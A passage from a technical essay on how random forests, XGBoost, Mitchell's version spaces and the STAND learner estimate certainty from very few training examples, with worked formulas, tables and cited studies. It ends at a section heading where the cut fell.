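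Two opposing errors explain the pattern. A small training set makes the forest's estimates vary from one sample to the next, which spreads them out too far. Averaging over trees pulls them toward the middle. Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana explained this pull in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). If the true probability is close to 0, a tree can only err upward, so the average of many noisy trees is too high. The same happens in reverse near 1. The pull matters most when the signal is strong, because the true probabilities are then extreme.

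More data reduces squared error due to sampling noise by a larger proportion than squared error due to consistent bias. With 16 continuous features and a true AUROC of 0.90, going from 200 to 4,000 examples cut the sampling-noise part from 0.008 to 0.002 and the bias part from 0.035 to 0.023. The forest ranked cases much better, with its AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.86, but it also became more under-confident. With a weaker signal, the same kind of forest went from clearly over-confident to slightly under-confident. A correction worked out at one training size could therefore shift the percentages in the wrong direction at another.

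Logistic regression's slope approaches 1 as data accumulate, if the model has the right form, but the forest's slope doesn't. Barreñada and colleagues write that forests whose slope exceeded 1 with 200 examples had an even higher slope with 4,000. This is common in their results, but the last row of the table shows an exception.

They conclude that fully grown trees are a poor choice for estimating probabilities. With 200 examples, a larger minimum node size raised the slope in all 48 scenarios, which helps an over-confident forest but harms one that is already under-confident. With 16 uncorrelated binary features of equal importance, a larger minimum reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.017 to 0.013 when the signal was weak, but increased it from 0.033 to 0.038 when the signal was strong. Adjusting the minimum also offers little with very few examples, because the paper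 mentions advice to set it at 5% or 10% of the sample, which is only two or three for 30 examples.

In a case study of patients with ovarian tumours, the forest's estimated probabilities formed sharp peaks around individual training patients with a given diagnosis. Where many such patients were close together, the peaks merged into a region of high probability that also held for new patients. Isolated peaks mostly reflected chance, but they did limited harm because few new patients fell on them. With thirty examples, though, most examples are isolated, so most of the forest's certainty would come from isolated peaks.

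Every scenario had at least 200 training examples and some irreducible noise in the labels. Tutoring tasks are nearly noise-free, so by this pattern forests should be under-confident on them. But in the AI2T simulations of multi-column addition, about 5% of the forest's 100% ratings were wrong, so a forest can be under-confident on most inputs and still be over-confident in its highest ratings.

### How boosting adds up corrections

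Gradient boosting works in log-odds. It starts from the same log-odds for every input, adds the output of one tree after another, and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function:

$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the number in the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *k*, and η is a step size below 1 that shrinks each correction.

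XGBoost chooses the number in each leaf from two quantities per training example. The gradient *g* = *p* − *y* is the current probability minus the true label, with *y* equal to 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The curvature *h* = *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and shrinks toward 0 as the prediction becomes certain. Write *G* and *H* for the sums of *g* and *h* over the examples in a leaf. Adding a number *w* to their log-odds changes the training loss by approximately

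$$G\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)\,w^2$$

where λ is a penalty on large values. This is smallest at

$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

The program uses the same arithmetic to choose the split that allows the largest drop in the penalized loss. It then recomputes every *p* and starts the next tree.

### XGBoost's default settings on a handful of examples

XGBoost's parameter list gives defaults of η = 0.3, λ = 1 and a minimum child weight of 1. The minimum child weight forbids any split that would create a leaf with *H* below 1, and with few examples this limit controls almost everything about the fitted model.

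Suppose the starting probability is 50%. Each example then has a curvature of 0.25, so a leaf needs at least four examples to reach the minimum of 1. If a leaf has exactly four and all are positive, *G* is −2 and *H* is 1, so the leaf's value is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The step size reduces this to 0.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 57%. At 57%, each example's curvature is slightly lower, and the four sum to 0.98. This is below the minimum, so the program can't form the same leaf in the next round.

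When a training set is half positive and half negative and one feature decides the label, XGBoost splits on that feature in round after round. The certainty grows until the examples on each side have too little weight for another split. No other feature can be split on then either, because the whole training set has a total weight below 2. The certainties in the table follow from the formulas above. The accuracies assume the same 400 irrelevant features as before, and that XGBoost picks one at random when several features separate the examples equally well.

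| Training examples | XGBoost's final certainty | Accuracy on new inputs | Laplace's rule for one leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 57% | 65% | 83% |
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| 20 | 90% | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 30 | 94% | nearly 100% | 94% |
| 100 | 98% | nearly 100% | 98% |

With six examples the program can't make any splits, so it gives 50% for everything. With more examples, certainty and accuracy rise together, though certainty is somewhat too low. In leaves of ten or more examples, the certainty is close to what Laplace's rule gives. This is a by-product of the minimum weight, which stops training in a leaf of *m* examples when *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) drops below 1. At that point the remaining doubt is about one in *m*.

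The good results in this table depend on a perfect rule existing. If the labels of the ten examples were assigned by coin flips, at least one of the 400 irrelevant features would still separate them perfectly 54% of the time. XGBoost would then report the same 75% certainty, but its accuracy would be 50%. Its certainty depends on how many examples a leaf holds and how the settings limit the corrections, not on how many other features would have fitted just as well.

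The level of certainty also depends heavily on the settings. With the minimum weight set to 0 and everything else unchanged, a model trained on the ten examples would reach a certainty of about 99% after 100 rounds. The stopping rule determines the percentage, as it does with separation in logistic regression.

Unequal classes make the minimum weight more restrictive because XGBoost, since version 2.0, can estimate the starting probability from the training labels. According to its *Intercept* page, a user who wants a fixed 50% has to set it by hand. The notes for XGBoost's *3.0.3 Patch Release (Jul 30 2025)* (2025) describe a newer method that uses the average label. With equal classes, that still gives 50%. If eight of ten examples are positive, it gives 80%, where each example has a curvature of only 0.16 and a leaf needs seven of them. Ten examples can't fill two such leaves, so the program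 can't split them and reports 80% for every input. With nine positives for every negative, a leaf made up only of negatives needs 12 of them in the first round, which requires a training set of 120.

By default, XGBoost uses every example and every feature in every round, so its result doesn't depend on random draws as a forest's does. This makes it easier to track certainty, because any change in the ratings comes from the new example. The ratings can still change abruptly. Going from seven balanced examples to eight can turn a model that makes no splits into one that does, and a single new example can change which feature the first split uses.

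### Are boosted probabilities too extreme or too moderate?

Two well-known studies seem to contradict each other on how boosting distorts probabilities. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that boosted trees gave scores too close to the middle, while David Mease, Abraham Wyner and Andreas Buja, in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation* (2007), found that boosting pushed probabilities toward 0 and 1.

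The two studies converted scores to probabilities differently. The 2005 study used AdaBoost, an early form of boosting in which the trees cast weighted votes, and rescaled the vote to run from 0 to 1. The trees rarely all agree, so the result is rarely close to 0 or 1. The paper's main recommendation was to correct such scores afterwards with extra labelled data. Mease and colleagues instead passed the summed score through a logistic function, as XGBoost does. The sum keeps growing with each round, so the probabilities become more extreme, while the labels the model assigns may stay as accurate as before or even improve. Their finding is more relevant to current programs, and it means that certainty can rise just because training ran longer, with no gain in accuracy.

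With plenty of data and some tuning, boosted trees tend to give better probabilities than forests. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) compared the two on eight classification datasets, and boosting had the lower log loss on all of them, for instance 0.273 against 0.300 on a census dataset. But the smallest dataset had more than 6,500 training examples, and the researchers chose the step size and tree depth by searching over several values. A teacher with thirty examples has no spare data for choosing settings, which largely determine the percentage the model gives.

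### Separating a lack of data from noise

A forest might give 50% because both outcomes are equally likely, or because it was trained on too few examples to determine which is more likely. More examples would help only in the second case. Uncertainty from a lack of training data is called epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the outcome itself is called aleatoric. A measure of epistemic uncertainty alone would be useful to a teacher, because it should fall as the examples accumulate.

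The most common method compares the members of an ensemble. The entropy of a probability *p*, in bits, is

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. If the *M* members give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M with average *p̄*, the epistemic part is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

$$\text{epistemic} = \mathcal{H}(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{H}(p_m)$$

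If every member predicts 50%, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0. If half predict 0% and half predict 100%, the average is still 50%, but the epistemic part is 1 bit.

This can't work directly on fully grown trees, because each tree predicts either 0% or 100%. Its own entropy is then always 0, and the formula would count all uncertainty as epistemic even when the labels are pure noise. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, therefore limited tree depth and applied Laplace's rule to the leaves.

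They also tried a method that works within a single leaf. For each possible rate of positives θ, it measures how well θ explains the leaf's labels compared with the best-fitting rate. A label is plausible to the extent that some well-fitting θ clearly favours it. Epistemic uncertainty is high when both labels are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when neither is. Working through the definitions for a few leaves gives these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

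| Positives and negatives in the leaf | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

In the last two rows, the uncertainty shifts from epistemic to aleatoric as a mixed leaf gains examples, which is what should happen. But the row for three positives shows almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though three examples are weak evidence about the true rate.

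Each method also misses something that the other detects. Suppose half the trees put an input in a leaf with three positives and the other half put it in a leaf with three negatives. The single-leaf method averages its results over the trees and gives 0.09, the same value it would give if the trees agreed. The entropy method gives 0.28 bits. Now suppose all the trees put the input in leaves with three positives. The entropy method gives an epistemic uncertainty of exactly 0 because the trees agree, and it treats the doubt that Laplace's rule adds as noise in the outcome, even though more data would help when a leaf has only three examples.

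Shaker and Hüllermeier tested both methods by having a forest of 50 trees decline to answer the inputs it was least certain about. If the uncertainty estimates are informative, accuracy on the remaining inputs should rise as the forest declines more inputs. Accuracy did rise on a set of 267 heart scans and a set of 768 diabetes records, with 70% of each used for training, and they report very similar results on other datasets. Forests trained on a few hundred examples can therefore rank their predictions usefully by certainty. They found no systematic difference between the two methods. The epistemic and aleatoric measures also worked about equally well, so the experiment gives little evidence that forests can distinguish a lack of data from noise.

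Boosted trees need a different approach, because each tree corrects the ones before it and can't stand alone as a model. Malinin and colleagues trained ten boosted models of 1,000 trees each and measured how much they disagreed. To make the models differ, they either trained each tree on a random half of the data or added random noise to the gradients. They also tested a version that needs less compute, which builds the ensemble from a single boosted model at different stages of its training.

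They scored error detection on a scale where 100 means ranking by uncertainty puts all the errors first and 0 means the ranking is random. On the census data, total uncertainty scored 72 for both a single model and the ensemble. The epistemic part alone scored 49. The results were similar across the eight classification datasets, so training ten models instead of one barely helped identify wrong answers.

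Epistemic uncertainty was much better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar kinds of input, which the researchers took from an unrelated dataset and mixed in. On the census data, it separated these from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.89, while total uncertainty scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The single-model version scored 0.85 there but was usually weaker, because the stages of one model are too similar.

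Malinin and colleagues attribute the poor result on errors to the epistemic part being far smaller than the aleatoric part, so it added little to the total. Their models were trained on thousands of examples. With thirty, the epistemic part should be much larger and might well help to detect errors, but their experiments don't cover that case. Neither group retrained its models on growing amounts of data to see whether the epistemic part falls as accuracy rises. A teacher would rely on that property.

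With XGBoost's defaults, the ensemble method fails on very small samples. Ten models trained with different seeds would be identical because the defaults involve no random choices. Training each tree on a random half of the data makes the models differ, but it also halves the weight available for splits. A balanced training set would then need about 16 examples, instead of eight, before a typical tree could make its first split.

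*Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees* (Jonathan Brophy and Daniel Lowd, 2022) describes another method. For a new input, it finds the training examples that most often share a leaf with that input across all the trees, and uses the spread of their known values as the uncertainty. It needs only one model and did as well as or better than earlier methods on 22 datasets. However, it predicts numbers rather than classes, and it relies on finding a reasonable number of similar training examples for each input, which in a training set of ten would include most of the set.

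## How does a learner that keeps every good rule compute its certainty?

When several rules fit the examples equally well, a random forest samples some of them at random, and XGBoost uses one that its settings favour. A learner can instead keep all of them, a set called the version space, and base its certainty on how much they agree. Tom Mitchell developed this idea in the late 1970s. His method gives an unusually strong guarantee, but only for simple rules and error-free labels. STAND can handle more complicated rules and occasional labelling mistakes, but without that guarantee.

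### Mitchell's version space

Suppose every input has three yes-or-no features, *a*, *b* and *c*, so the input 101 has *a* and *c* but not *b*. The learner considers only "and" rules. Such a rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them.

The teacher's first example, 111, is positive. Only the eight rules that forbid nothing accept it. The second example, 011, is negative. It differs from the first only in lacking *a*, so the true rule must require *a*. Four rules remain: "*a*", "*a* and *b*", "*a* and *c*", and "*a* and *b* and *c*".

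Now the learner sees 101. Two of the four rules accept it and two reject it, so the examples so far don't determine its label. If the teacher labels it positive, the learner discards the two rules that require *b*. The table shows how many of the remaining rules accept each input at each stage.

| Input | After 111 positive and 011 negative | After 101 positive | After 110 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
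| 111 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 110 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 101 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 100 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 011, 010, 001, 000 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Inputs without disagreement | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With 400 features there are about 10¹⁹¹ "and" rules, far too many to list, so Mitchell's method stores only the least restrictive rules that fit the examples (the general set, *G*) and the most restrictive (the specific set, *S*). After the first two examples, *G* contains only "*a*" and *S* contains only "*a* and *b* and *c*", and the other two rules lie between them. The whole version space accepts an input if every rule in *S* accepts it, and rejects an input if every rule in *G* rejects it. The learner can therefore check for unanimity without looking at the rules in between.

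### Why unanimous predictions are always right

If the true rule is among those the learner considers and all the labels are correct, the true rule fits every example and never leaves the version space. So when all the remaining rules agree about an input, their prediction is right, because the true rule is one of them.

This holds whether the learner has seen two examples or two thousand. It also holds if the teacher picks the examples in an odd order or gives ten nearly identical ones, which would undermine most statistical guarantees. A poor choice of examples only leaves more inputs on which the rules disagree.

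The majority vote is not guaranteed to be correct on those inputs. After the first two examples, three of the four rules reject 100, but the majority is wrong if the true rule is "*a*". Treating three out of four as 75% certainty assumes that the four rules were equally plausible before any data arrived. Mitchell's method does not make this Bayesian assumption.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) made this kind of caution a formal standard for learning algorithms. An opponent chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either predict correctly or answer "don't know" and receive the label. A single wrong prediction fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a set limit. An algorithm is better the fewer times it answers "don't know".

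For a finite set of rules and noise-free labels, a simple algorithm predicts when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise, it answers "don't know" and requests the label, which eliminates at least one of the disagreeing rules. A learner that starts with |*H*| rules can therefore answer "don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either person is and wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 89 questions are always enough. Memorising the result for every possible guest list could take 1,024 questions.

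A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "don't know" very often, though. For "and" rules over *n* features, the number of "don't knows" it needs can grow like 2 to the power *n*/2, while a learner that is allowed to guess can keep its mistakes to *n* + 1. For 20 features, that is on the order of a thousand "don't knows" compared with 21 mistakes. Negative examples are the main obstacle. If an input lacks five features and its label is negative, the learner finds out that at least one of the five matters, but not which.

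### How the unanimous share grows with data

A learner that always answered "don't know" would also never be wrong, so it matters how many inputs the unanimous predictions cover. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied coverage, the share of inputs on which a learner makes a prediction, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

They first proved that no learner that guarantees zero errors can answer an input on which the fitting rules disagree. Whatever answer it gives, at least one fitting rule gives the opposite answer, and the data don't exclude that rule from being the true one. If it is, the learner is wrong. They also point out that this best possible policy, answering only when all the fitting rules agree, differs from that of most programs, which abstain when a model's percentage falls below a cut-off.

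If the examples are a random sample of *m* inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\left(\ln 2\cdot\min(|H|,|X|)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where |*H*| is the number of rules and |*X*| the number of possible inputs. The three-feature case has 27 rules and 8 inputs. At 95% confidence, the formula guarantees coverage of 15% after 10 examples, 57% after 20, 83% after 50 and 91% after 100. Doubling the number of examples halves the share of inputs that might remain undecided.

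For larger sets of rules, the guarantee requires too many examples to be useful. In the earlier case with one decisive feature, 400 irrelevant ones and 80,601 candidate rules, it has no force until the learner has about 56,000 examples. But when half the training examples are positive, the unanimous share in that case can be calculated directly, and it rises quickly as examples are added.

| Training examples | Share of new inputs on which all fitting rules agree |
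|---|---|
| 6 | 0% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 30 | 99.7% |

After ten examples, a rule picked at random from those that fit is right 62% of the time and gives no indication of which predictions are uncertain. The full version space, which contains every rule that fits, gives predictions for only about one input in ten, but they are always correct. By twenty examples, it gives predictions for nearly all inputs.

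The formula is so much more pessimistic because it has to hold for the worst possible set of rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a set that comes close to the limit. Each rule in it accepts exactly one input and rejects all others, so each negative example eliminates only one rule. With 400 irrelevant features, by contrast, one example typically eliminates a large share of the wrong rules.

The same reasoning applies to the linear boundaries that logistic regression uses. To check for unanimity, the learner adds the new input to the training set as a positive, then as a negative. If some boundary separates the classes both times, the boundaries that fit the training data disagree about the input. The earlier example had negatives at −2 and −1 and positives at 1 and 2. A boundary at 0 makes the input 0.5 positive, and one at 0.7 makes it negative, so the learner answers "don't know". Logistic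 regression gave the same input a probability anywhere from 62% to 99%, depending on when training stopped. The input 1.5 lies between two positives, so every boundary that fits the data makes it positive.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no general guarantee of coverage is possible for infinite sets of rules, such as the set of all linear boundaries. In their counterexample, the inputs lie on two arcs that curve toward each other, with one class on each arc. Any new point on an arc lies outside the straight lines joining the points already seen, so some linear boundary can always separate it from them. Coverage therefore stays at zero however many examples the learner gets. For more favorable data, such as a mixture of normally distributed clusters, they proved that coverage rises with more examples.

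### What label errors and "or" rules do to the method

The guarantee fails when a label is wrong. Suppose the true rule is "*a*", one of the four that remained after the first two examples. If the teacher mistakenly labels 101 negative, the learner eliminates the true rule and keeps only "*a* and *b*" and "*a* and *b* and *c*". A correct positive label for 110 then leaves only "*a* and *b*". The learner now has a unanimous answer for all eight inputs, but it is wrong about 100 and 101. If the teacher later labels 100 correctly, no rule fits and the version space is empty. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook section on the method, describes how easily this happens. The stage just before this is worse for a teacher, because the learner is completely certain and nothing shows that it is partly wrong.

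*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) partly removes the requirement that every rule the learner keeps must fit every example. Its method builds a version space for each new piece of information and keeps only the rules that appear in all of them. The version space for one example may include rules that don't quite fit it, as long as the space can be described by its most general and most specific rules.

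When the outcome itself is noisy, any method needs many more observations to be certain. Li and colleagues give a bound of 185 tosses for estimating a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the learner could observe the chance directly, one observation would be enough. They left open whether there is a general way to make a noise-free method work with noise, and what to do when the true rule is not among those considered. Researchers have since extended unanimous prediction to noisy data, with the weaker guarantee that each prediction matches the best rule in the set, which may itself be wrong.

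"Or" rules cause a different problem, even with perfect labels. If the learner allows any combination of "and" and "or", it can express every possible way of labelling the inputs. Three features give eight inputs and 256 ways to label them. After two examples, 64 of those fit, and 32 of them accept any given unseen input. After seven examples, two are left, and they disagree about the eighth input. The version space is always split evenly on unseen inputs, so the learner never learns anything beyond the examples.

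Many real tasks need rules that contain "or". For example, a step in a fractions problem may be correct if the denominators match or if the student has already converted them. A learner for such tasks has to prefer some of the rules that fit its examples over others. Decision-tree learners do this by favouring small trees and by searching greedily, which means they take the best available split at each point and never revise it.

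### Which trees STAND keeps

Weitekamp and colleagues presented the current version of STAND at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. STAND keeps the trees that a greedy learner could have grown if it had made its close choices differently. This set is far smaller than the set of all "or" rules that fit the examples, so its trees agree often enough to be useful.

A tree learner scores each possible split by its gain, a measure of how much better the split separates the labels. An ordinary tree takes the split with the highest gain and breaks ties at random. STAND follows every split whose gain falls short of the best by no more than a tolerance α:

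$$\text{gain}(t)\geq(1-\alpha)\,\text{gain}(t^*),\qquad \alpha=0.1\left(1-\frac{N}{50}\right)$$

Here *t*\* is the best split and *N* is the number of training examples at that point in the tree. The tolerance is 8% with 10 examples and 4% with 30. From 50 examples upward, α is 0 and the learner keeps only splits that tie exactly with the best. Weitekamp and colleagues reason that a gain measured on few examples is imprecise, so a split that looks slightly worse may prove best with more data.

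Even with this tolerance, STAND keeps mostly features that tie exactly for the highest gain when the data is clean and there are very few examples. With ten balanced examples, for instance, a feature that separates them perfectly has the highest possible gain. A feature that gets one example wrong has only 67% of that gain by the usual Gini measure, so STAND drops it.

Following every good split would normally make the tree grow too large to manage. STAND avoids this by merging nodes, the points where a tree divides its examples. Two branches that select the same training examples have the same best splits, so STAND sends both to one shared node. In the seven-example case from the 2024 paper, three features tied for the first split, giving six branches. Two of those features divide the examples the same way, so the six branches lead to only four nodes.

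Merging also shortens the description of the rules. One leaf in that case corresponds to the expression

$$(X_4 \mid X_6)\,(X_2 \mid \lnot X_5)$$

where the upright bar separates alternatives and ¬ means that the feature is absent. Choosing one alternative from each bracket gives four different "and" rules, all of which select the same training examples. STAND stores four literals, meaning single conditions on a feature, instead of four separate rules.

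STAND is fast enough to use while a teacher works. In the 2024 timings, it retrained in 5.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.4 for a single decision tree, while screen updates took a second or more with forests and XGBoost. STAND also doesn't break ties at random, so its structure usually changes little after a new example, and it avoids the noise that comes from refitting a forest.

### The general and specific sets in STAND

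The alternative splits along the paths to a leaf serve as *G*, since they are the least restrictive conditions that the greedy search found sufficient to separate the examples. For *S*, STAND records every other feature value that all the training examples in a leaf share. Any of these values could be part of the true rule, since no example in the leaf contradicts it.

*S* lowers the certainty when an input lacks a condition that may be required but that the examples have not yet tested. Suppose the true rule is "*a* and *b*", and every negative example so far lacks *a*, though some have *b*. The tree can separate the labels using *a* alone, so *G* accepts any input with *a*. But all the positive examples also have *b*, so *b* is in *S*. When an input has *a* but not *b*, the mismatch with *S* lowers the certainty, even though every tree the learner kept would accept the input.

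The case with one decisive feature and 400 irrelevant ones shows how quickly the two sets shrink. The table counts two kinds of irrelevant features. Those that separate all the examples perfectly go into *G*. Those that happen to have the same value in all the positive examples go into *S*, unless they are already in *G*.

| Training examples, half of them positive | Irrelevant features that separate all examples | Irrelevant features shared by all positives |
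|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 20 | less than 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 30 | less than 0.01 | 0.02 |

After ten examples, *G* often contains only the correct feature. *S* takes about twice as many examples to narrow down, because only examples inside the leaf can remove a feature from it. A certainty based on both sets stays low for longer than one based on the trees alone.

STAND's space is still an approximation. Weitekamp and colleagues describe its *G* as a strict subset of the true general set, because a greedy search misses some rules. For example, if an input is positive when it has exactly one of two features, neither feature alone helps separate positive from negative inputs, so the first split may be on something irrelevant. The true rule can then be missing from the space, so Mitchell's guarantee doesn't carry over, and complete agreement within STAND is evidence that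 a prediction is right but doesn't prove it.

### How the 2026 version computes certainty

STAND computes a separate score for each label. Each score is a product of two factors:

$$\text{certainty}(x)=\text{Cert}_S(x)\times\text{Agr}_G(x)$$

The specific certainty, Cert*_S*, is high when the input matches what the training examples with that label have in common. The general agreement, Agr*_G*, is high when the alternative conditions in *G* lead to the same label. The score is the product of the two, so a low value for either one lowers it.

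This invented example uses simple fractions for both factors and omits the full program's weights. A new step reaches a point where three splits tied. Two of them lead to a positive leaf and one to a negative leaf, so the agreement is 2/3 for "correct" and 1/3 for "incorrect". The examples in the positive leaf share five other features, and the new step has four of them. The examples in the negative leaf share ten, and the new step has three of them.

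| | Agreement | Specific certainty | Score | Score if the two had to sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar step, "correct" | 2/3 | 4/5 | 53% | 84% |
| Familiar step, "incorrect" | 1/3 | 3/10 | 10% | 16% |
| Unfamiliar step, "correct" | 2/3 | 2/5 | 27% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar step, "incorrect" | 1/3 | 1/10 | 3% | 11% |

The two scores for the familiar step add up to 63%. The other 37 percentage points reflect doubt that would remain whichever label was the better guess, because the step doesn't fully resemble the examples of either kind.

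The last column shows why STAND doesn't scale its scores to sum to 100%. The unfamiliar step reaches the same leaves as the familiar one but has fewer of the features shared there, so its raw score for "correct" is rightly lower, at 27% instead of 53%. With scaling, the unfamiliar step would get the higher certainty, 89% compared with 84%. Ordinary two-class probabilities must sum to 100%, so they can't show that an input is unlike both classes.

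The drawback is that STAND scores aren't necessarily calibrated, because the product doesn't account for how often similar predictions have been right. STAND also treats all the trees it keeps as equally good, without estimating which are more likely to be true.

### Hierarchical shrinkage

An optional version of STAND adds hierarchical shrinkage, a correction that Agarwal, Tan and colleagues introduced for ordinary decision trees in 2022. It addresses the familiar problem of a leaf with three positives out of three. Instead of taking 100% at face value, it follows the path from the root of the tree down to the leaf and trusts each change in the share of positives only as far as the number of examples supports it. In its original form, the estimate for an input that passes through nodes 0 to *L* is

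$$\hat p = p_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{p_l-p_{l-1}}{1+\lambda/N_{l-1}}$$

where *p*ₗ is the share of positives in node *l*, *N*ₗ is the number of examples there and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose 12 of 20 training examples are positive, the first split leads to a node with 6 positives out of 8, and the next leads to a leaf with 3 out of 3. The share of positives rises from 60% to 75% to 100%. With λ at 25, the formula shrinks the first rise from 15 points to 6.7 and the second from 25 points to 6.1, so the estimate for the leaf is 73%. With ten times as many examples in every node, it would be 92%. The formula uses more of the tree's information than Laplace's rule does, because its estimate for a small leaf also uses the larger groups above it.

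STAND's version has three strength settings. Weitekamp and colleagues tried a range of values for each and used 25, 25 and 100 for most of their tests. Stronger shrinkage on one setting improved accuracy and productive monotonicity, the share of certainty changes that move toward the correct label, but they chose a moderate value to keep precision high among ratings close to 100%. Another setting reduced the number of old errors that came back after retraining, but also slightly reduced productive monotonicity. They therefore tuned the program partly on a measure they also use to compare it with other learners.

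Shrinkage didn't help everywhere. On the six standard datasets, it lowered STAND's average accuracy by about one point.

### The 2024 formula

In 2024, STAND computed certainty in a different way and called it instance certainty. It measured how much of each leaf's description would survive if the new input turned out to have that leaf's label. For leaf *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the number of literals in its parts of *G* and *S*. Accepting the new input as a member would force the learner to drop every literal that the input contradicts, which leaves *A*′ᵢ. Averaged over the positive leaves *L*₊(*x*) that the input reaches, the score is

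$$IC_{+}(x)=\frac{1}{|L_{+}(x)|}\sum_{i\in L_{+}(x)}\frac{A'_i}{A_i}$$

The program computed the same average for negative leaves and reported the larger of the two averages, using AI2T's rating scale of −100% to 100%.

For example, the leaf described by (*X*₄ | *X*₆)(*X*₂ | ¬*X*₅) has four literals in *G*. Suppose it has five more in *S*, and a new input satisfies three of the four and four of the five. Then *A* is 9, *A*′ is 7 and the score is 7/9, or 78%. Multiplying the two shares, 3/4 and 4/5, would give 60%.

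The two approaches differ most when *S* is long, as it usually is early in training. If *S* has 50 literals and the input matches them all but satisfies only two of the four conditions in *G*, the 2024 score is still 52/54, or 96%, while the product is 50%.

The old formula also left out the side with the lower percentage. An input with 90% from the positive leaves and 89% from the negative leaves was rated +90%, the same as if no negative leaf had accepted it.

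An instance certainty of 100% did have a clear interpretation. Confirming the predicted label would teach the learner nothing, since no literal would drop out. A low score meant that confirmation would remove part of the space. Instance certainty is therefore a natural guide for choosing the next problem, but it describes only what happens if the prediction is right. The learner learns most when a step rated 100% turns out to be wrong, because it then has to rebuild part of its tree.

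### Where STAND's certainty goes wrong

Weitekamp and colleagues warned in 2024 that a certainty of 100% may be false if the training examples are very similar or include few negatives. This happens because of how *S* handles "or" rules. Suppose a step is correct when it has *a* together with either *b* or *c*. If the teacher has given positive examples of both kinds but no negative that would separate them, they all sit in one leaf, and the only relevant feature they share is *a*. A new step with *a* but neither *b* nor *c* is incorrect, but it matches everything in *S* and every condition in *G* accepts it, so the learner rates it 100% correct.

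A single negative example with *a* alone would expose the mistake, but ordinary teaching rarely supplies one. As the program improves, it proposes fewer wrong steps for the teacher to reject, and it seldom makes the same kind of mistake twice. Earlier studies found that people teaching such programs usually found important exceptions by accident. Examples that are too alike are also unlikely to include the exception that would force a split. The two wrong steps that AI2T rated at 97% after only two demonstrations fit this pattern.

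Wrong labels do much less damage than in Mitchell's method. In the best case, a mislabelled example ends up in a leaf of its own and affects few predictions. In the worst case, it ends up among correctly labelled examples, changes which splits look best and removes valid conditions from *S*. The error can keep the learner from ever becoming perfect, but it doesn't make the space collapse.

STAND ran out of memory when given tens of thousands of examples with very noisy features. Merging saves memory only if different splits often select the same examples, and splits on noisy features seldom do. Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that limiting tree depth might prevent the failure, but they did not design STAND for such data, and a teacher with thirty examples won't run into the problem.

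The space can also grow before it shrinks, which is a more serious difficulty for that teacher. In Mitchell's method, each new example can only remove rules, but in STAND an unexpected label can add branches, and each new leaf has its own *S*. Weitekamp and colleagues therefore concluded in 2024 that the total size of the space is a poor measure of progress.

The same growth can lower certainty just as the model improves. In the earlier rule, "*a* with *b* or *c*", suppose there are 400 irrelevant features and ten positive examples in one leaf. Those ten examples share an average of 0.8 irrelevant features by chance. The teacher then marks a step with *a* alone as wrong, and the learner splits the leaf into one for *b* and one for *c*, with five examples each. Five examples share about 25 irrelevant features by chance, and a typical new step has only half of them. The split corrects a real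 error and so raises the learner's accuracy, but it lowers the learner's certainty on many steps that it already got right.

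## Do changes in certainty predict changes in held-out accuracy?

When STAND splits a leaf to correct an error, its certainty can fall on steps it already had right. Weitekamp and colleagues measured how often certainty moves the wrong way like this, using a metric called productive monotonicity. They ran one set of simulations for the AI2T paper in 2024 and another for the version of STAND published in 2026, and STAND scored better than random forests and XGBoost. However, productive monotonicity is only loosely connected to whether certainty tracks accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence that STAND's certainty tracks accuracy than it seems.

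### Counting moves toward the truth

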